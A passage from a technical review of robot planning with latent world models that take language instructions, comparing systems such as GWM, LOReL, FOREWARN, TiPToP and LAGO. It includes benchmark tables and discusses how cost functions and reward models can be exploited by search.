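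An instruction can enter the planner somewhere other than the cost, but the planner still needs a cost. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), a policy takes the instruction and the current view and proposes actions, and the planner starts its search around these proposals. The cost is still the distance between each imagined future and an encoded visual goal. If the instruction named the kitchen and the goal image showed the hall, the search would start toward the kitchen and then drift toward the hall. Without the cost, the system would be only a policy, with no way to rank the imagined futures.

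### Why a sentence has no place among video features

V-JEPA 2-AC represents a frame with 360,448 numbers, while MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, represents a sentence with 384, so the planner can't subtract one from the other. A network could convert between the two lengths, but a deeper problem is that training on video doesn't determine where in the latent space any particular scene ends up.

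Rotating all the feature vectors from LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor by the same angle would change neither the squared prediction error nor the SIGReg penalty, which treats all directions alike. Suppose each image has only two features, and a sentence encoder happens to give "the mug is on the plate" the vector (3, 4). Even if one trained model gave an image of that scene the same vector, another model with the same loss could give it (−4, 3), which is (3, 4) rotated by 90 degrees.

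| | Mug on the plate | Mug beside the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Distance from the sentence | 0 | 4 |
| Features after a quarter turn | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Distance from the sentence | 7.1 | 3.2 |

The two images are still 4 apart after the turn, so planning toward a photograph works equally well in both versions. But after the turn the sentence is closer to the wrong image, and nothing in the training favours one version over the other. V-JEPA 2's training uses absolute differences. A rotation would change these, but reordering the 1,408 numbers for every patch would not. *Grounded World Model* (2026) concludes that a purely visual latent space "provides no direct comparison between an imagined future and a language goal".

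The features may well contain enough information to determine whether the mug is on the plate, but a system needs examples that connect words with images to find out which features those are.

A text-to-image generator has already learned from such examples. *JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to draw pictures of the finished task from the instruction alone, then encodes them with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder. This represents the instruction in the same feature space as the video. However, the generator never receives an image of the robot's own table, so the distance from a camera frame to the drawing would mostly measure how much the two tables differ. The system passes the encoded drawings to a policy instead of computing this distance. The policy trains on up to 1,024 drawings of each instruction and can learn what they have in common.

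Two other systems connect instructions to a world model without generating a goal image. *Grounded World Model* predicts in a feature space already aligned with language, and *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) learns to map an instruction to a target state in the world model's latent space.

### Why answering questions is not enough

Meta's team connected video features with words on a large scale, but for a different purpose. They attached the V-JEPA 2 encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, through a projector, a small network that turns visual features into the kind of vectors the language model normally receives for words. The team first trained the projector alone on image captions, then the whole model on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions about videos. The training used 88.5 million image-text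 and video-text pairs.

The resulting model scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which uses questions about videos to test memory, physics and other skills. The best earlier model of similar size scored 82.7%. In a more controlled comparison, the team froze several encoders and paired each with the same language model and 18 million training examples. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven tests. Three image encoders averaged between 45.7% and 49.1%, although two of them had learned from captions and V-JEPA 2 had not. Features learned from video alone can therefore contain a lot of information that language can express.

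Yet V-JEPA 2-AC still needed goal images, because answering questions and planning require different functions:

$$\text{(features, question)} \to \text{answer}, \qquad \text{(predicted features, goal)} \to \text{cost}.$$

The projector converts visual features into input for the language model, but no component converts a sentence into visual features. Inside the language model, the vectors for the video and the words form one sequence, and training adjusts them only to make the correct next word more likely, so the vectors for an image of a mug on a plate don't have to be near those for "the mug is on the plate". Running the projector backwards wouldn't help either, because the language model receives 288 visual vectors per frame and the sentence doesn't specify most of what they describe. *V-JEPA 2* calls this work only a possible "starting point" for language goals.

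There is a good objection to this premise. The planner could pass each imagined future to the language model, ask "Is the mug on the plate?", and use the probability of "yes" as its score:

$$C(\hat z_T, \ell) = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid \hat z_T, \ell).$$

This is a valid cost function, so a question-answering model can supply what the planner lacks. The premise holds only in that training a model to answer questions doesn't ensure that the resulting cost function is good enough to plan with.

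One difficulty is that the language model learned from features of real videos, while the planner would give it predicted ones. Meta's team also got better answers when they adjusted the encoder along with the language model. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the original encoder's features, so its predictions might not suit a projector trained with the adjusted encoder. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes reducing this mismatch by training the world model to predict features of a VLA's own frozen vision encoder, which are already aligned with language. People could then ask questions about predicted futures to understand the policy. The proposal uses the world model to train the policy further, not to plan.

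The answers may also give the search too little guidance. If the probability of "yes" is 0.001 when the mug is 30 cm from the plate and still 0.001 when it is 10 cm away, the planner can't rank the second future higher. Pixel error had the same flaw when the mug didn't yet overlap its position in the goal image.

A search also tends to pick out futures that the scorer wrongly rates highly. V-JEPA 2-AC considers 8,000 candidates for each action. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" to one failed future in a thousand, about eight of those candidates would be wrongly scored as successes. In *CriticHack*, a reward model gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, which shows that this kind of error can affect a robot's behaviour.

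Finally, if each question takes 50 milliseconds, asking 8,000 would take almost seven minutes per action. Asking only about the ten best candidates would take half a second, but the planner would need another cost function to choose those ten.

### Keeping the instruction out of the prediction

If the gripper closes 5 cm to the left of the mug, the mug stays on the table whether the user asked for the mug or the sponge. The instruction therefore belongs in the cost, $C(\hat z, \ell)$, not in the prediction, $\hat z = P(z, a)$.

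A predictor that also received the instruction could lower its training error by forecasting the outcome from the instruction and relying little on the actions. This could happen because most recordings labelled "put the mug on the plate" end with the mug on the plate. During planning, the predictor might then forecast success even for a plan that closes the gripper on empty air, and the cost would no longer separate good plans from bad ones.

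The premise needs a qualification when the camera can't show the whole scene. "Take the mug out of the cupboard" is evidence that there is a mug in the cupboard, which would help a model predict what the robot will find when it opens the door. The instruction still doesn't change what opening the door does, because it only gives the model information about the present scene.

The premise also applies only to models that predict the effects of candidate actions. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts future V-JEPA 2 features from past camera frames and the instruction, without a candidate action. Its policy then uses the prediction to choose actions. Like π0.7's image generator, the model estimates how the scene will change as the robot performs the task, so the prediction has to depend on the instruction.

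#### How JEPA Dots separates the two

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA Dots*, built this separation into a small robot model in November 2026. A single image network processes frames from two cameras, and its output $F$ then follows two paths. One produces dynamics features without using the instruction. The other first adjusts the output according to the instruction,

$$\tilde F = F + \gamma(\ell) \odot F + \beta(\ell),$$

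and then produces task features. Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contain one number for each channel of the image network, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its own number. An instruction can thus strengthen some visual features and weaken others.

Both sets of features go into a transformer, a network in which each part of the input can draw on information from the others. Attention masks limit what each output can draw on.

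| Output | Past dynamics features | Supplied actions | Instruction and task features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted future features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next actions from the policy | Yes | No | Yes |

The masks also block indirect routes, so the instruction can't reach the prediction through an intermediate layer.

To test the separation, Pan and colleagues changed the instruction, for example from putting a bowl on the stove to putting it on a plate, while keeping the camera frames and the supplied actions the same. The policy's actions changed, but the predicted features did not change at all. The masks guarantee this whatever the network's weights are, so the result confirms that the code works as designed but isn't evidence of something the model learned. The masks don't keep language out of training, though, because learning to follow instructions also adjusts the image network that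 both paths share.

In a more informative test, the robot ran in 60 simulated scenes, once with each of the two bowl instructions. It achieved both goals in 50 scenes. A version that didn't adjust the visual features to the instruction achieved both in 56, so that adjustment wasn't needed to follow these instructions.

In the best of three training runs, JEPA Dots succeeded in 84.9% of trials across 40 LIBERO tasks. The three runs averaged 81.9%. The training data included all 40 tasks with the same instructions, so the results don't show whether the model can follow new ones. The model did worst at putting a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, succeeding in 45 of 300 trials.

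JEPA Dots also doesn't plan when it controls the robot. The policy chooses the actions, and the prediction branch only provides a training signal. Pan and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical policy without that branch, so it's unclear how much prediction contributed.

A side experiment with a different model came closer to planning. The system used the instruction to retrieve a goal image from the training demonstrations, and a policy proposed eight action sequences. A frozen world model then predicted the outcome of each, and the robot executed the one whose predicted features were closest to those of the goal image. It succeeded in 50.5% of 2,400 trials, compared with 58.7% when it picked a proposal at random. Choosing by a poor score can therefore be worse than choosing at random, even when a separate model makes the predictions. The retrieved images may partly explain the result,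 because they came from other recordings in which the objects could be in different places, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Why not use a policy?

The most serious objection to having a latent world model take instructions is that a policy can take them directly, without a cost function. A world model can still help train that policy.

*VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language model that receives camera images and an instruction. The model produces vectors meant to represent the coming movement, and a latent world model uses them to predict the V-JEPA 2 features of later frames. The prediction error trains the vision-language model. This step doesn't require recorded robot actions, so the training could include 220,000 videos of people handling objects. At run time, a separate network turns the vision-language model's output into robot actions.

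VLA-JEPA succeeded in 97.2% of trials on LIBERO and 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. When trained without the videos of people, it succeeded in 96.1% and 62.9%, so the videos helped mainly when conditions differed from training. But on a real arm, the policy tended to grasp objects that didn't match the instruction. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of fine-grained reasoning about the text. π0.5 was better at reaching for the right object but often moved outside the arm's safety limits.

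*JEPA-WAM* by Lin, He and colleagues (2026) describes a different system from the one of the same name by Liu and colleagues, though it is also a policy that uses prediction only in training. Its results on LIBERO-Plus show that progress with video features can come without equal progress in language.

| Version | All changes | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, partly learned from captions | 73.2% | 74.1% |
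| V-JEPA 2.1 features | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 features and prediction loss | 79.2% | 68.2% |

Each step improved the average but made the policy slightly worse at handling reworded instructions. The drops are small, and the encoders differ in more than their exposure to captions. Still, the drops fit Lin and colleagues' claim that their prediction loss teaches patterns of change that are largely independent of language. They suggest making the prediction depend on the instruction, which wouldn't violate the fourth premise because their predictor, like PLaW-VLA's, receives no candidate action.

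Fu and colleagues' LeWAM, from October 2026, can use the same model to act directly or to plan. It needs a goal image to plan, but receives no goal when it only has to complete the task it was trained on. Each task has its own model. On ten simulated tasks, planning toward goal images succeeded in 93.5% of trials on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. In the block-pushing task, planning added 14.7 percentage points to the success rate of LeWAM's own policy, which shows that a planner can improve on a policy when the goal is a real later frame from the same recording. On three real-robot tasks, LeWAM acted without planning and succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 28.9% for π0.5 and 38.9% for a standard imitation-learning method.

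| System | How it receives the goal | What the world model does at run time |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Goal images | Predicts outcomes of candidate actions |
| LeWAM, planning | Goal image | Predicts outcomes of candidate actions |
| LeWAM, task completion | None, one model per task | Nothing |
| VLA-JEPA | Instruction | Nothing |
| JEPA-WAM, by Lin and colleagues | Instruction | Nothing |
| JEPA Dots | Instruction | Nothing |
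| PLaW-VLA | Instruction | Predicts one future for the policy to use |

None of these systems both takes an instruction and uses a world model to compare candidate actions, so high scores for the policies in the table are not evidence that latent planners can follow language.

The objection seems right for tasks that resemble the demonstrations, where policies already follow instructions and act much faster than planners. Zhou and colleagues' argument for planning with DINO-WM concerns tasks that nobody has demonstrated. But a planner wouldn't automatically interpret instructions any better than a policy. If its cost function matched an instruction to the wrong mug, the planner would look for actions that move that mug.

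### Six requirements

A latent planner that takes instructions should meet the following requirements, each of which researchers can test.

1. **A comparable space.** Given an imagined future with the mug on the plate, the cost should be lower for "put the mug on the plate" than for "put the mug beside the plate". This has to work with predicted features as well as real ones. The test also needs scenes in which the words matter. Strohm and colleagues note that the usual block-pushing task, with one object and one goal region, can't support varied instructions.

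2. **Unchanged dynamics.** Changing the instruction while keeping the scene and the actions fixed should leave the predictions the same. Masks like those in JEPA Dots guarantee this. For a model that lets the instruction into its predictor, the switching test would show how far the predictions move.

3. **Spatial precision.** The cost should respond when the mug moves by a few centimetres, if the instruction makes that difference matter. Compressing an image too much could make such precision impossible. When Lin and colleagues mixed the features of neighbouring patches in their prediction target, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 79.2% to 74.7%.

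4. **Guidance over long tasks.** The cost should generally fall during a successful recording, including the stage when the gripper moves away from the plate to fetch the mug. A fall in recordings isn't enough, because the planner will also consider futures unlike any recording. The robot should therefore do better with the cost than when it picks candidates at random, a comparison that the retrieved goal images failed.

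5. **Affordable labels and speed.** A method that required a caption for every robot movement would lose much of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage of learning from a small amount of unlabelled robot video. Speed matters as well, since V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action even without a language model, while Lin and colleagues' policy took 85 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions on different tasks. Small planners can be much faster, and LeWAM averaged 52.5 plans per second in simulation.

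6. **Goals beyond end states.** "Put the mug on the plate without touching the sponge" requires a cost for the whole predicted path, $C(\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_T, \ell)$. A simple test would offer the planner two plans with the same final scene, only one of which touches the sponge on the way.

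## Scoring imagined futures against an instruction

One way to let a planner take instructions is to keep the world model and the search, but replace the distance to a goal image with a score of how well each imagined future fits the instruction. Researchers had a working version in 2021. It has been harder to find a score that works for instructions and scenes outside its training data and stays accurate while a planner searches for the futures that score highest.

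### A classifier for finished tasks

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduces LOReL. Its classifier, $R(s_0, s, \ell)$, estimates the probability that going from the first image $s_0$ to the image $s$ completes the instruction $\ell$, and this probability is the score. A separate network, trained without language, predicts the camera image that each candidate action sequence would lead to. The cross-entropy method then searches for the sequence whose predicted image scores highest.

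The classifier learned from recordings that crowd workers had described. For "open the left drawer", each positive example pairs the instruction with an early and a late frame from a recording with that description. Some negative examples pair the instruction with frames from a different recording, and others use the right frames in reverse order, so that the drawer closes. Without the reversed examples, the classifier can tell positives from negatives by recognising a drawer and ignoring what happens to it. Across five tasks on a real arm, LOReL succeeded in 66% of trials on average, but only 36% without the reversed examples.

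LOReL also allowed an unusually direct comparison with goal images, because its planner could use the same kind of search with either. In a simulation with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, it succeeded in 56% of trials when given instructions. When it instead scored futures by their pixel distance from a goal image, it did about as well as random movement, because it matched the arm's position and left the objects alone. A better measure of image similarity improved the success rate, but it remained far below the rate with instructions. The comparison somewhat favours language, since the classifier had been trained on labelled data from the same scene and the image distances had not.

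A pretrained language encoder made the score fairly robust to new wording. When volunteers rephrased the instructions creatively, success fell from 56% to 46%, while a version that learned language from scratch fell from 40% to 21%. New scenes are a bigger problem. The real-robot classifier was trained on 6,000 descriptions of 3,000 recordings at one desk, and a kitchen would need its own data. The classifier also compares only two images, so it can't detect whether the robot closed the drawer slowly.

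### Scores from general vision-language models

A network already trained on internet images and captions might make those descriptions unnecessary. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained policies using CLIP's similarity between a camera image and a short prompt as the reward. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough to teach a simulated humanoid the tasks the paper showcases. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an unmodified CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of language goals.

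Both methods score images that the agent has actually reached. A latent planner has only predicted features, so it needs a way to connect them to the vision-language model. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) tried mapping between the two in both directions, using a model that compares eight-frame video clips with sentences.

WM-CLIP, a baseline for GenRL, uses a small network to estimate the vector that the video-language model would give to a future imagined by the world model. The reward is the cosine similarity between that vector and the instruction's vector. GenRL instead turns the instruction into a sequence of target states in the world model and rewards the agent for matching them. Neither method needs captions for the agent's recordings, because the networks that connect the world model to the video-language model learn from video alone.

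GenRL needs one more step because sentence vectors lie some distance from the vectors of matching videos. Mazzaglia and colleagues added random noise to video vectors and trained a network to remove it. At run time, they pass the sentence's vector through the same network, as if it were a noisy video vector.

On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert, GenRL averaged 0.80 over 14 simulated tasks and WM-CLIP averaged 0.70. When WM-CLIP used a model that compares single images with text, its average fell to 0.30. Scoring movement thus mattered more than the direction of the connection. But both systems use the score to train a new policy for each instruction, while a planner needs useful scores in each new situation as it arises.

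### Describing each future in words

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system that chooses among action plans at run time on a real robot arm. It samples 100 plans from an imitation policy and reduces them to six distinct ones by grouping similar plans. A latent world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned to take the predicted features as input, then describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". The same model uses these descriptions and the instruction to pick a plan.

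The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task. The new instructions reverse what counts as a good plan. In the cup task, for example, the user warns of oil on the handle, so the robot should hold the rim instead.

| Method | Cup | Bag of crisps | Fork into bowl | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
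| Success classifier on predicted features | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Language model, picks without describing | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

On familiar instructions, a plain classifier did just as well. But it takes no instruction, so it kept choosing the handle even when the handle was oily. The third row shows that a language model alone isn't enough either, since it needed the intermediate description to account for the oil. The world model also mattered. FOREWARN described outcomes correctly 82% of the time from predicted features, compared with 85% from features of the actual outcome. A version that inferred outcomes from the list of actions was correct 37% of the time.

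This approach has two drawbacks. People wrote the descriptions used for fine-tuning by hand, and each task needed new recordings. Describing six outcomes also took 1.3 seconds, so the method suits choosing from a short list of a policy's plans better than an open search over thousands.

### Predicting in a space that already includes language

*Grounded World Model* (GWM), released in April 2026 and later revised, avoids both drawbacks by changing the space in which the world model predicts. LOReL and FOREWARN each trained a model to connect predictions with language. GWM instead predicts the visual features of a video-language embedding model already trained to find videos that match a text.

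That embedding model has two parts, both frozen. The vision encoder $E$ turns a short clip into 1,620 feature vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The readout $B$ compresses those features, or a text, into a single vector of length 1. GWM adds a predictor $P$ between the two.

The predictor also has to receive the robot's actions, and GWM supplies them as pictures. For each candidate, a renderer draws the robot at five future moments, as the camera would see it, against a black background. The current camera frame goes in front, which makes a clip of six frames. The clip shows where the arm will go but not what it will do to the mug. Predicting that is the predictor's job, and it learns by minimising

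$$\|P(E(o, r(a))) - E(o_{\text{future}})\|^2,$$

where $o$ is the current frame, $r(a)$ the drawings of the robot and $o_{\text{future}}$ the clip that the camera went on to record. Training therefore needs only videos with the robot's movements and the camera's calibration. It needs no captions and no record of which attempts succeeded.

At run time, the readout converts each predicted future and the instruction into vectors, and the planning cost is their negative cosine similarity:

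$$C(a, \ell) = -\cos\big(B(P(E(o, r(a)))),\; B(\ell, E(o))\big).$$

The instruction's vector also depends on the current frame, so "the object on the left" can refer to different objects in different scenes. GWM meets the requirement of unchanged dynamics because its predictor never receives the instruction.

Suppose, with invented vectors of two numbers, that "pick up the mug" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and "pick up the sponge" becomes (0.96, 0.28).

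| Imagined future | Vector | Cost for the mug | Cost for the sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper lifts the mug | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| Gripper lifts the sponge | (1, 0) | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| Gripper closes on air | (0, 1) | −0.60 | −0.28 |

The three predictions are the same for both instructions, but the lowest cost moves from the first row to the second. Real margins are narrower; in a later simulated test, the best object's average similarity exceeded the runner-up's by 0.007 to 0.105.

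### The WISER test

The team built WISER, a set of simulated tasks, to test whether the lowest-cost future is the right one when the necessary movements are already available. Each scene has four coloured cubes and three printed pictures, and the robot might be told to put a particular cube on "the country that London belongs to". The 288 test tasks use new pictures, colours and wording, but the same 12 movements as the training tasks. Every 20 steps, GWM's planner retrieves 12 candidate trajectories from the demonstrations and follows the one with the lowest cost.

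GWM completed 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. Ten VLAs, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 90% on the training tasks and 22% on the test tasks. They still moved competently in the test scenes but often took the wrong cube or chose the wrong picture.

Some of this gap comes from the set-up. GWM's 87% depends on a rule that splits each instruction into a picking part and a placing part and switches between them when the gripper touches the cube. GWM completed 73% when given the whole instruction at once. The best VLA, InstructVLA, reached 47% with whole instructions and 30% with split ones, so 73% against 47% is the fairer comparison.

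The embedding model also has 8 billion parameters, while the vision-language model inside InstructVLA has about 2 billion. Given the features of the real future instead of predicted ones, the planner completed 93% of the test tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model but only 33% with the 2-billion-parameter version. A frozen model of about 2 billion parameters might therefore have done worse than InstructVLA. The results show that a planner can use a strong embedding model's knowledge of language, but they don't establish that freezing a model is better than fine-tuning it.

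The ablations show which parts of the design the result depends on.

| Version | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | 92% | 87% |
| Real future instead of a predicted one | 90% | 93% |
| Trajectories of a different robot arm | 87% | 83% |
| Another video-language model, 9 billion parameters | 92% | 76% |
| One demonstration each of half the task categories | 78% | 72% |
| Predicts the single pooled vector | 92% | 61% |
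| Actions as numbers | 74% | 24% |
| Video generator in place of the predictor | 15% | 17% |
| No prediction | 8% | 9% |

Predicting only the readout's final pooled vector would be simpler and take less compute. It worked equally well on training tasks but dropped to 61% on new ones. Most of the drop came from placing, where the robot reached the right picture in 66% of tasks instead of 88%. DINO-WM similarly lost accuracy when it used one vector for a whole image, probably for the same reason.

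Numeric actions did even worse. A drawing puts the arm and the cubes in the same picture, so the encoder can easily identify the cube under the gripper. When the predictor gets joint positions instead, it has to learn from 1,728 demonstrations where each position puts the gripper in the image, and what it learned evidently didn't carry over to new scenes. Drawings also explain the result in the third row, where a predictor trained only on a Franka Panda arm could score the movements of an xArm6, because the renderer can draw any arm with a known geometry.

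Without the predictor, the planner did no better than picking one of the 12 candidates at random, which would succeed 8.3% of the time. The drawings alone don't show where the cube ends up. The video generator produced plausible clips that didn't follow the commanded movements, so the clips' scores barely distinguished the candidates.

### Comparison with a planner that uses symbols

For tests outside WISER, the team trained a new predictor on about 75,000 real recordings from Droid and 35,000 simulated ones. The most informative comparison is with TiPToP, which plans from an instruction without a latent world model.

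*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines ready-made parts. One network estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and another suggests grasps. Google's vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER finds the objects and translates the instruction into predicates such as On(crackers, tray). A planner then finds a collision-free sequence of movements that makes the predicates true. If a drink can is blocking the crackers, the robot moves the can first.

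TiPToP uses no robot training data but succeeded in 98 of 165 trials, compared with 55 for a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. On the simplest tasks, π0.5 was slightly ahead, with 27 successes to 22 in 40 trials. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues attributed 31 of 55 failures to bad grasps and only 6 to the vision-language model. TiPToP observes the scene once and then executes its whole plan, so it can't retry when an object slips.

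*Grounded World Model* compares GWM with TiPToP and two other systems on 14 instructions in a simulated scene, with five trials each. Ten of the instructions are requests for an object, such as "the thing you could eat", and four are requests to put a block into a bin.

| System | Form of the goal | Successes in 70 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | Instruction | 70 |
| TiPToP | Instruction | 66 |
| π0.5 | Instruction | 37 |
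| V-JEPA 2-AC | One goal image | 25 |

The gap between GWM and TiPToP is weak evidence about language, because only one of TiPToP's four failures came from misinterpreting the instruction. The other three were slipped grasps. The two systems use the same grasp network and motion planner but choose a grasp differently.

The figure for π0.5 depends heavily on the scoring rule. The figure includes any pick in which the object rose 1 cm, even if the robot then dropped it. Under the rule used for the other systems, π0.5 succeeded in 7 trials. It usually reached for the right object, so most of its failures were in holding on to it.

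V-JEPA 2-AC chose from the same candidate trajectories as GWM but compared their predicted outcomes with a goal image. It succeeded in every trial where the target was the bowl or the green bin and failed in all the others. Choosing at random among three objects to pick and two bins to fill would succeed about 27 times in 70, so the image distance gave no useful information about which object to choose. The test put V-JEPA 2-AC at a serious disadvantage, because it normally replans after every step and gets extra subgoal images for such tasks. Still, the result shows that selecting by image distance can fail where selecting by a language score is reliable, even with the same candidates.

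The camera position affects GWM as well. With the camera on the opposite side of the table, it succeeded in 65 of 70 trials. It failed all five trials with the instruction "the yellow object" because the banana looked small and lay in the gripper's shadow. The team picked the better view after looking at both, so the 70 out of 70 from that view is somewhat optimistic. Averaging the scores from the two cameras also gave 70 successes.

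On a real arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 trials and TiPToP 52, with picking and placing counted separately. TiPToP made no mistakes about the instructions, while GWM twice chose an object close to the right one. Five of TiPToP's eight failures came from one instruction, to put something into a yellow box. TiPToP models an open box as a solid block, so it found no way to put anything inside. GWM has the practical advantage of running entirely on one consumer graphics card. It scores 16 candidates in about 2.5 seconds, while TiPToP's request to a remote model typically takes 6.

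### How much the score decides

In these tests, the system used GWM's language score only to choose which of a few objects to pick up, or where to put one down, which is a narrower role than "planning with language" suggests. A separate module groups the points from a depth camera into objects, proposes 16 feasible grasps spread across them, and plans a collision-free path for each. The system averages GWM's scores for each object and picks the object with the best average, and the grasp network then chooses the grasp. TiPToP's vision-language model chooses objects and placements about as well without predicting anything.

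Tasks in which the same object can change in different ways would make a stronger case for prediction. A test with three cabinets partly meets this need. The candidates were three drawer pulls and three grasps of objects on the table, and GWM chose the right pull for five of six instructions, missing only "the smallest cabinet". TiPToP would have needed new predicates and a new controller for drawers. Shen and colleagues added a wiping skill in under a day, so the extra work is modest, and someone had to construct the drawer pulls for GWM too.

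Two other experiments used GWM's cost function to guide a search without ready-made proposals. Both used the cross-entropy method to search for the end point of a straight movement across the table, starting from an uninformed guess and scoring 30 candidates in each of five rounds. When told to point at one of four photographs, the robot found the right one every time. When told to push a cube of a given colour, it moved that cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials.

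The robot never moved the wrong cube in those 300 trials, so the cost identified the target reliably. It was less reliable at distinguishing a solid push from a miss or a nudge, even though the search covered only the end point's two coordinates. Finding a grasp this way would also require searching over the gripper's height, angle and timing. GWM can rank good proposals, but so far it can only partly replace the module that makes them.

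GWM's scores cover about three seconds of movement, and the robot receives separate instructions for picking and placing. Because each score uses six frames, not only the last, it could in principle penalise a plan that touches the sponge on the way to the plate. In the experiments, GWM handled phrases like "neither a toy nor a container", but these describe an object, and none of them forbids a movement.

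### When the search finds the score's mistakes

A wider search would also give the planner more chances to pick a future that scores well only by mistake. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that such mistakes can be rare in the training data and still dominate the result, because the search concentrates on them.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this for planners with goal images by executing the current best plan after every round of the search. In DINO-WM's task of passing through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost at least 14% of their solved problems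 in this way, and the other six lost 8% or less.

The predicted cost can't be used to detect these plans, because the planner has already optimised it. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the robot's movement from consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred movement. With this penalty, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning time increased by at most 3.1% across their tests.

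That check catches wrong predictions, but it misses scoring errors, such as when the predicted future correctly shows the wrong mug on the plate and the score rates it almost as highly as success.

Reward models for robots make this kind of mistake. In the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, the reward model Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure hides this weakness because many of the failures accomplish little and are easier to tell from successes. Training against a second model, RoboReward-8B, made wrong-drawer failures 11.6 percentage points more common in simulation.

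Luo and colleagues found that training makes an outcome more frequent when that outcome scores higher than the ones it can replace. They used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it didn't raise it. To fix the problem, they re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer adds nothing to the score. On the real arm, this reduced wrong-drawer failures from 24.2% to 10.8%. The fix wouldn't work directly in a latent planner, because the planner's predicted features contain no separate objects to put back.

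*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give the same robot trajectory contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. A planner that uses such a model could therefore favour different actions in the same scene when told to "put the mug on the plate" than when told to "place the cup on the dish".

GWM avoids much of this problem because it scores only a short list of candidates. If one future in a thousand were wrongly scored as the best, as in the earlier example, a list of 16 random candidates would include at least one such future 1.6% of the time, and the 150 candidates in the pushing search would include one 14% of the time. The pushing results cover only the plans from the final round, so they don't show whether the planner found better pushes in earlier rounds and then lost them. Executing the plan after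 every round, as Tian and colleagues did, would show whether this happens with a language score.

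## Predicting the goal's latent state from an instruction

A network can predict the goal's features from an instruction. The planner then minimizes the distance to those features, just as it does when they come from a photograph. SuSIE and π0.7 generate an image of the goal, but this approach skips that step. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* introduced a system of this kind, LAGO, in June 2026.

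### One predictor for actions and instructions

LAGO uses the same frozen DINOv2 encoder as DINO-WM. Its predictor $P$ takes the features of the current image and either an action or an instruction. Given an action, it predicts the features one time step later. Given an instruction $\ell$ and a completion value $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it predicts a subgoal, which is the features the scene should have once a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining task is done. At $\rho = 1$, the task is finished.

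A frozen language encoder first turns the instruction into 768 numbers. Small networks then compress either the action, or the instruction and completion value together, into 64 numbers. LAGO attaches these to the features of every image patch, along with a learned tag that marks whether they stand for an action or a subgoal.

Each use of the predictor has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = \|P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{subgoal}} = \|P(z_j, \ell, \rho) - z_k\|^2.$$

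The first loss needs recordings with actions. The second needs demonstrations with a caption but no actions. Training picks an earlier frame $j$ and a later frame $k$ from a demonstration of $G$ frames and sets

$$\rho = \frac{k-j}{G-1-j}.$$

In a demonstration with frames numbered 0 to 100, frame 60 is halfway between frame 20 and the end, so the pair of frames 20 and 60 gets a completion value of 0.5.

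The predictor never receives an action and an instruction together, so changing the instruction can't change the predicted effect of an action. But training on language adjusts weights that the predictor also uses for actions, as in JEPA Dots.

### Planning toward several subgoals at once

At every planning step, LAGO predicts five subgoals, with completion values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one directly from the current image, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the next. After the robot moves, LAGO predicts all five again from the new image, so it never has to check whether the robot has reached a subgoal.

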